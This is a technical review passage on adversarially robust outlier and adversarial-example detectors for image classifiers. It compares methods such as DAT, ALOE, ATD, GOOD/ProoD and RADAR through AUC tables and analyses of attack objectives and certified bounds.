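These images have 196,608 values each, so a distance of 7 corresponds to changing every value by about four brightness levels. The face detector was trained against an attack that could move an image a distance of up to 80, much farther than the test attack could. When the test attack was allowed a distance of 100, no detector had an AUC above 0.135 against attacked outliers. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence against gradient masking, and it does show that the attack doesn't fail completely. The published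 results include no distances between 7 and 100, so it is unknown where in that range the robustness ends.

On three sets of natural images, the face detector's AUC was slightly higher under the radius-7 attack than on clean images. An effective attack on the same images could not raise the AUC. Sampling is a likely cause, because each AUC was computed from about 1,000 outliers and some of the clean AUCs also differ between the two tests. Differences of a few thousandths therefore mean very little.

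### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, combined the detector with a classifier in one network. Their method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), computes a detection score from the classifier's class scores f(x)[y]:

$$-E(x)=\log\sum_y \exp\big(f(x)[y]\big).$$

E is the energy, which should be low for real images. One part of the training loss is ordinary adversarial training of the classifier, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The other part trains the network to give real images a higher score than perturbed outliers. The method makes those outliers by picking a class at random and running PGD towards it with no limit on the size of the perturbation, for 40 or 50 steps of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Training starts from an already robust classifier and freezes the batch normalisation statistics, which otherwise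 made the second stage unstable. The method drops the explicit gradient penalty used in 2022, because adversarial training of the classifier already keeps the gradients small.

Detection was tested with PGD on the outliers, at an L2 radius of 1.0 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC before and after the attack for two scores, the energy score above and the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability).

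| Model | Score | CIFAR-100 outliers | SVHN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Confidence | 0.876 → 0.636 | 0.963 → 0.831 |
| DAT | Confidence | 0.871 → 0.648 | 0.961 → 0.833 |
| DAT | Energy | 0.848 → 0.665 | 0.801 → 0.605 |
| RATIO | Confidence | 0.916 → 0.752 | 0.984 → 0.913 |

DAT does about as well as a robust classifier trained without outliers. It was trained on outliers perturbed by up to 4.0, four times the distance allowed in the test, but this was not enough to protect it. The result for its energy score still fell by nearly 0.2 in both columns. One possible reason is that training lowers the score only where each PGD run ends, which may be far outside the region that the test attack can reach. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap between DAT and RATIO to the training objectives, since RATIO is trained directly for detection and DAT mainly for generating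 good images. They also tested DAT with RATIO's stronger image augmentation, and it did no better.

The ranking of the methods changes with the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, DAT ended highest, falling from 0.703 to 0.515, while standard adversarial training fell from 0.743 to 0.409 and RATIO from 0.732 to 0.380. On ImageNet, with a radius of 3.0 and CIFAR-10 outliers, DAT fell to 0.487, below standard adversarial training at 0.530.

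The attack on the confidence score had a questionable objective. It raised the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, which is the average of −log p over the classes. That average can grow because one class becomes extremely unlikely, even if the model's confidence falls. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a loss of 2.03. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 give 3.53, although the confidence has dropped from 0.90 to 0.50. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, the loss is not consistent, so a better attack might lower the confidence results further. The attack on the energy score doesn't have this fault, because it raises the quantity that the detector uses.

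Training with more PGD steps did not make the classifier more robust. Going from 40 to 50 steps on CIFAR-10 improved the generated images but lowered robust accuracy from 75.75% to 74.65%. For one ImageNet network, going from 30 to 65 steps lowered robust accuracy from 45.84% to 40.74%. These figures measure the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, not its detection score.

### Attacks that make a detector reject normal images

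Several earlier methods had also trained outlier detectors on perturbed images. ACET, by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, searches around outliers for the point where a classifier is most confident and lowers its confidence there. ATOM, by Chen and colleagues, likewise defends only against altered outliers. ALOE, from the same group, perturbs both kinds of image. With U for equal probabilities over all classes, it minimises

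$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,U)\Big].$$

ALOE's published CIFAR-10 tests used a budget of only 1/255. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues retrained ALOE and other defences at 8/255 and attacked the detection score directly with PGD at the same budget. Each attack used one random start and a step size of 2.5 times the budget, divided by the number of steps. They used only ten steps against most defences, but 100 against ATOM and their own detector, ATD. They did not include ACET in the comparison.

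The table shows average AUCs over eight sets of outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. OSAD is a defence that adds denoising layers and an image-reconstruction task, and HAT is a form of adversarial training for classifiers. The figures for ALOE, OSAD and HAT use OpenMax, which recalibrates class scores to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
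|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 0.868 | 0.584 | 0.606 | 0.261 |
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| HAT | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues stress that almost all earlier defences did worse than random guessing. Every method in the table except ATD does so when the attacker alters both the normal images and the outliers. When the attacker alters only the outliers, ALOE, OSAD and HAT stay somewhat above 0.5. Only this narrower attack resembles the one asymmetrical adversarial training is supposed to resist.

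A score of 0.5 is also an odd reference point when both groups move. The normal-distribution model used earlier for AUCs shows why. If the clean groups are μ standard deviations apart, and the attacks raise the outliers' scores by a and lower the normal images' scores by b, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-a-b}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

ALOE with plain confidence as its score had AUCs of 0.843 without an attack, 0.664 with normal images attacked and 0.538 with outliers attacked. These give μ = 1.42, b = 0.82 and a = 1.29. Subtracting both shifts from μ leaves a gap of −0.69, which predicts an AUC of 0.31 with both groups attacked. The measured AUC was 0.287. For ATD, the same calculation predicts 0.69, and the measured AUC was 0.693. The model is crude, especially for averages over eight datasets, but it suggests that the dramatic results in the last column come mostly from adding two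 ordinary shifts. Azizmalayeri and colleagues similarly write that attacking both groups effectively doubles the budget.

ATOM's robustness closely followed its training objective. It had the highest clean AUC in the table, but its training did not defend normal images, so attacking only those images cut the AUC to 0.156. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUC was 0.728 when the attacker altered only the outliers and 0.089 when the attacker altered only the normal images.

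### The effect of leaving the detector out of the attack

OSAD's original evaluation attacked the classifier and measured how well the detector performed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared this with an attack on the detector, using the same budget. The detection figures match those for attacks on normal images, so the clean AUCs in the earlier table are a fair baseline.

| Method | No attack | Attack aimed at the classifier | Attack aimed at the detector |
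|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.837 |

The attack on the classifier lowered OSAD's AUC by 0.014, and the attack on the detector lowered it by 0.283, twenty times as much. To a developer who ran only the first attack, the detector would have seemed almost unaffected. The attack on the detector did less harm to classification, leaving OSAD's accuracy at 77.7%, compared with 41.9% under the attack on the classifier.

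ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) held up best in these tests. It uses a robust classifier to extract features from each image, and a small network then classifies those features as coming from a normal image or an outlier. Training perturbs both normal images and real outliers. It also uses artificial outliers from a generator, but leaves them unperturbed because the generator already makes them to fool the detector.

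The robust features were essential. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with features from an ordinary classifier but kept the adversarial training of the detector, the AUC with outliers attacked fell from 0.862 to 0.147. With robust features but no adversarial training of the detector, it was 0.720. Ordinary features probably fail because a small change to an image can move them so far that no detector built on them can correct for it. The same problem could affect any detector that uses the inner layers of an undefended classifier, as Metzen and colleagues' did, although they tested theirs at a much smaller budget.

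One-step perturbations computed on seven other models left ATD's AUC at 0.865 or above, even with both groups attacked. Those perturbations did not use ATD's own score, and the direct attack lowered the AUC to 0.693, so the higher figure does not measure ATD's robustness.

### Certifying a detector's score

Testing a detector with an attack gives only an upper limit on its worst-case AUC under attack, but a certified detector also has a guaranteed lower limit. In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein used interval bound propagation to develop GOOD, a certified outlier detector.

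The method tracks a range for every number in the network instead of a single value. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie within r of a centre c, and the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W and adds b. Its outputs then lie within r′ of c′, where

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, maps the two ends of each range to the ends of the new range. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper bound on the final score that holds for every input in the L∞ box. The calculation needs no search, so it can't get stuck, and no choice of steps, restarts or objective can beat the bound.

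The bound can be far too high. Take a detector with two pixels and the score max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), which is the absolute difference between the pixels. At (0.5, 0.5) with a budget of 0.1, each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true maximum is 0.2. Interval bounds give each term a maximum of 0.2 and add them to get 0.4, even though both terms can't be positive at once. If the acceptance threshold is 0.3, no attack can succeed, but a bound of 0.4 is too high to prove it. In a deep network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer.

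GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the upper bound low around outliers. For a detector with a single score, comparing the clean scores of normal images with the upper bounds for outliers then gives a guaranteed minimum AUC under any attack within the budget. The drawback is that training must favour networks whose ranges stay narrow, and these do not always separate clean images best.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later reduced this cost with ProoD, which certifies only a small detector and leaves the classifier alone. If p(in | x) is the detector's probability that x is a normal image, and there are K classes, the combined probability of class y is

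$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}\mid x)+\frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the same for every class, so the predicted class and the accuracy on normal images don't change. The classifier's own probability is at most 1, so the confidence cannot exceed p(in | x) + (1 − p(in | x))/K. With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.2 on p(in | x), no perturbation within the budget can raise the confidence above 0.28. With a certified limit of 0.9, the confidence could reach 0.91, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

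Neither guarantee covers an altered normal image that the classifier mislabels. But the same calculation could bound the scores of Yin and colleagues' original detectors, such as the cat detector's score in the box around each dog picture. If the bounds were tight enough, they would show how robust the detectors are to attacks that PGD misses. They might well be too loose for detectors trained only against PGD, because such training doesn't keep the ranges narrow.

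### Training a detector against attacks on the whole system

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) returns to adversarial examples, the original target of the 2019 detectors. Its method, RADAR, leaves the classifier f unchanged and trains a single detector g for all classes. The attacker knows both models and looks for a perturbation that f misclassifies and g labels as benign. The training objective is

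$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L_{\text{cls}}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+L_{\text{det}}\big(g_\phi(x+\delta),\text{adversarial}\big)\Big],$$

where φ stands for the detector's weights. The paper describes this as also minimising classification error, but f is fixed, so the first term can only influence which perturbations the detector trains on. The formula also has no term for accepting clean images. A detector that flagged everything would minimise it, so the training has to include clean examples labelled as benign.

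Maximizing the sum of the classifier's and detector's losses makes a poor attack, because the sum can increase even when the detector starts to catch the image. Suppose the classifier already misclassifies the image, with a loss of 5, and the detector gives it a 30% probability of being adversarial, for a loss of 1.20. A step that raises the classifier's loss to 7 and the detector's probability to 90% increases the total from 6.20 to 7.11.

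RADAR avoids this with two attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues. Selective PGD uses the classifier's loss only while the classifier is still right, and the detector's loss only while the detector still flags the image. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of one gradient that lies along the other. If the detector's gradient is (3, 4) and the classifier's is (−1, 0), the attack follows (0, 4), which moves the image closer to evading the detector and, for a small enough step, leaves the classifier's loss unchanged. With one detector for all classes, the attack also can't target the wrong one, as the original attack on Yin and colleagues' integrated system did.

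The paper reports that RADAR detects adaptive attacks substantially better on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, across six detector architectures, with no loss of classifier accuracy. Its tests are better than OSAD's because they take the detector into account. But the paper uses selective and orthogonal PGD both to train the detector and to test it, and a detector can learn to resist one family of attacks without resisting others. The classifier's accuracy is unchanged because the classifier was not retrained. Any harm to performance on clean images would appear in the rate at which the detector rejects them, and Tramèr's reduction suggests that a system with a very low rate and high robustness would be a major advance.

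### Which changes to the attack did the damage

A few of these experiments change one part of the attack and hold the rest nearly constant.

| What changed | Detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from classifier to detector | OSAD | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| Target, from classifier to detector | ATD | 0.918 | 0.837 |
| Images attacked, from outliers to normal images | ATOM | 0.447 | 0.156 |
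| L2 radius, from 7 to 100 | 2022 face detector, cats as outliers | 0.997 | 0.084 |

The largest losses come from changing the attack's objective or its perturbation limit. The ten-step attack on ALOE and OSAD shows that a short attack can defeat a detector when it targets the right score, so the effect of extra steps hardly matters for detectors that fail this easily.

Whether the result holds matters for the detectors that withstood attack, but there is little evidence about them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that 100 steps are more than enough to test ATD, which agrees with the 2019 finding, but ATD faced only one random start. The 2022 face detector was trained with fixed steps of 2.0 and withstood Auto-PGD, whose steps at a radius of 7 start at 14 and can shrink to about 0.1. This is the best sign that a detector trained at one step size can resist attacks that use others. However,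 the attack budget was far smaller than the distance covered in training, and the outliers looked nothing like faces.

Nobody appears to have trained any of these detectors with two step sizes to see whether the larger one destroys robustness, as it did for the airplane detector in 2019. The nearest case is the 2022 CIFAR-10 detector, which became fairly robust even though its steps of 0.1 were 40% of the budget for normal images, close to the 50% at which the airplane detector failed. But its steps were only 20% of the budget for outliers, and it used the L2 norm, in which large steps don't confine the perturbation to a coarse grid.
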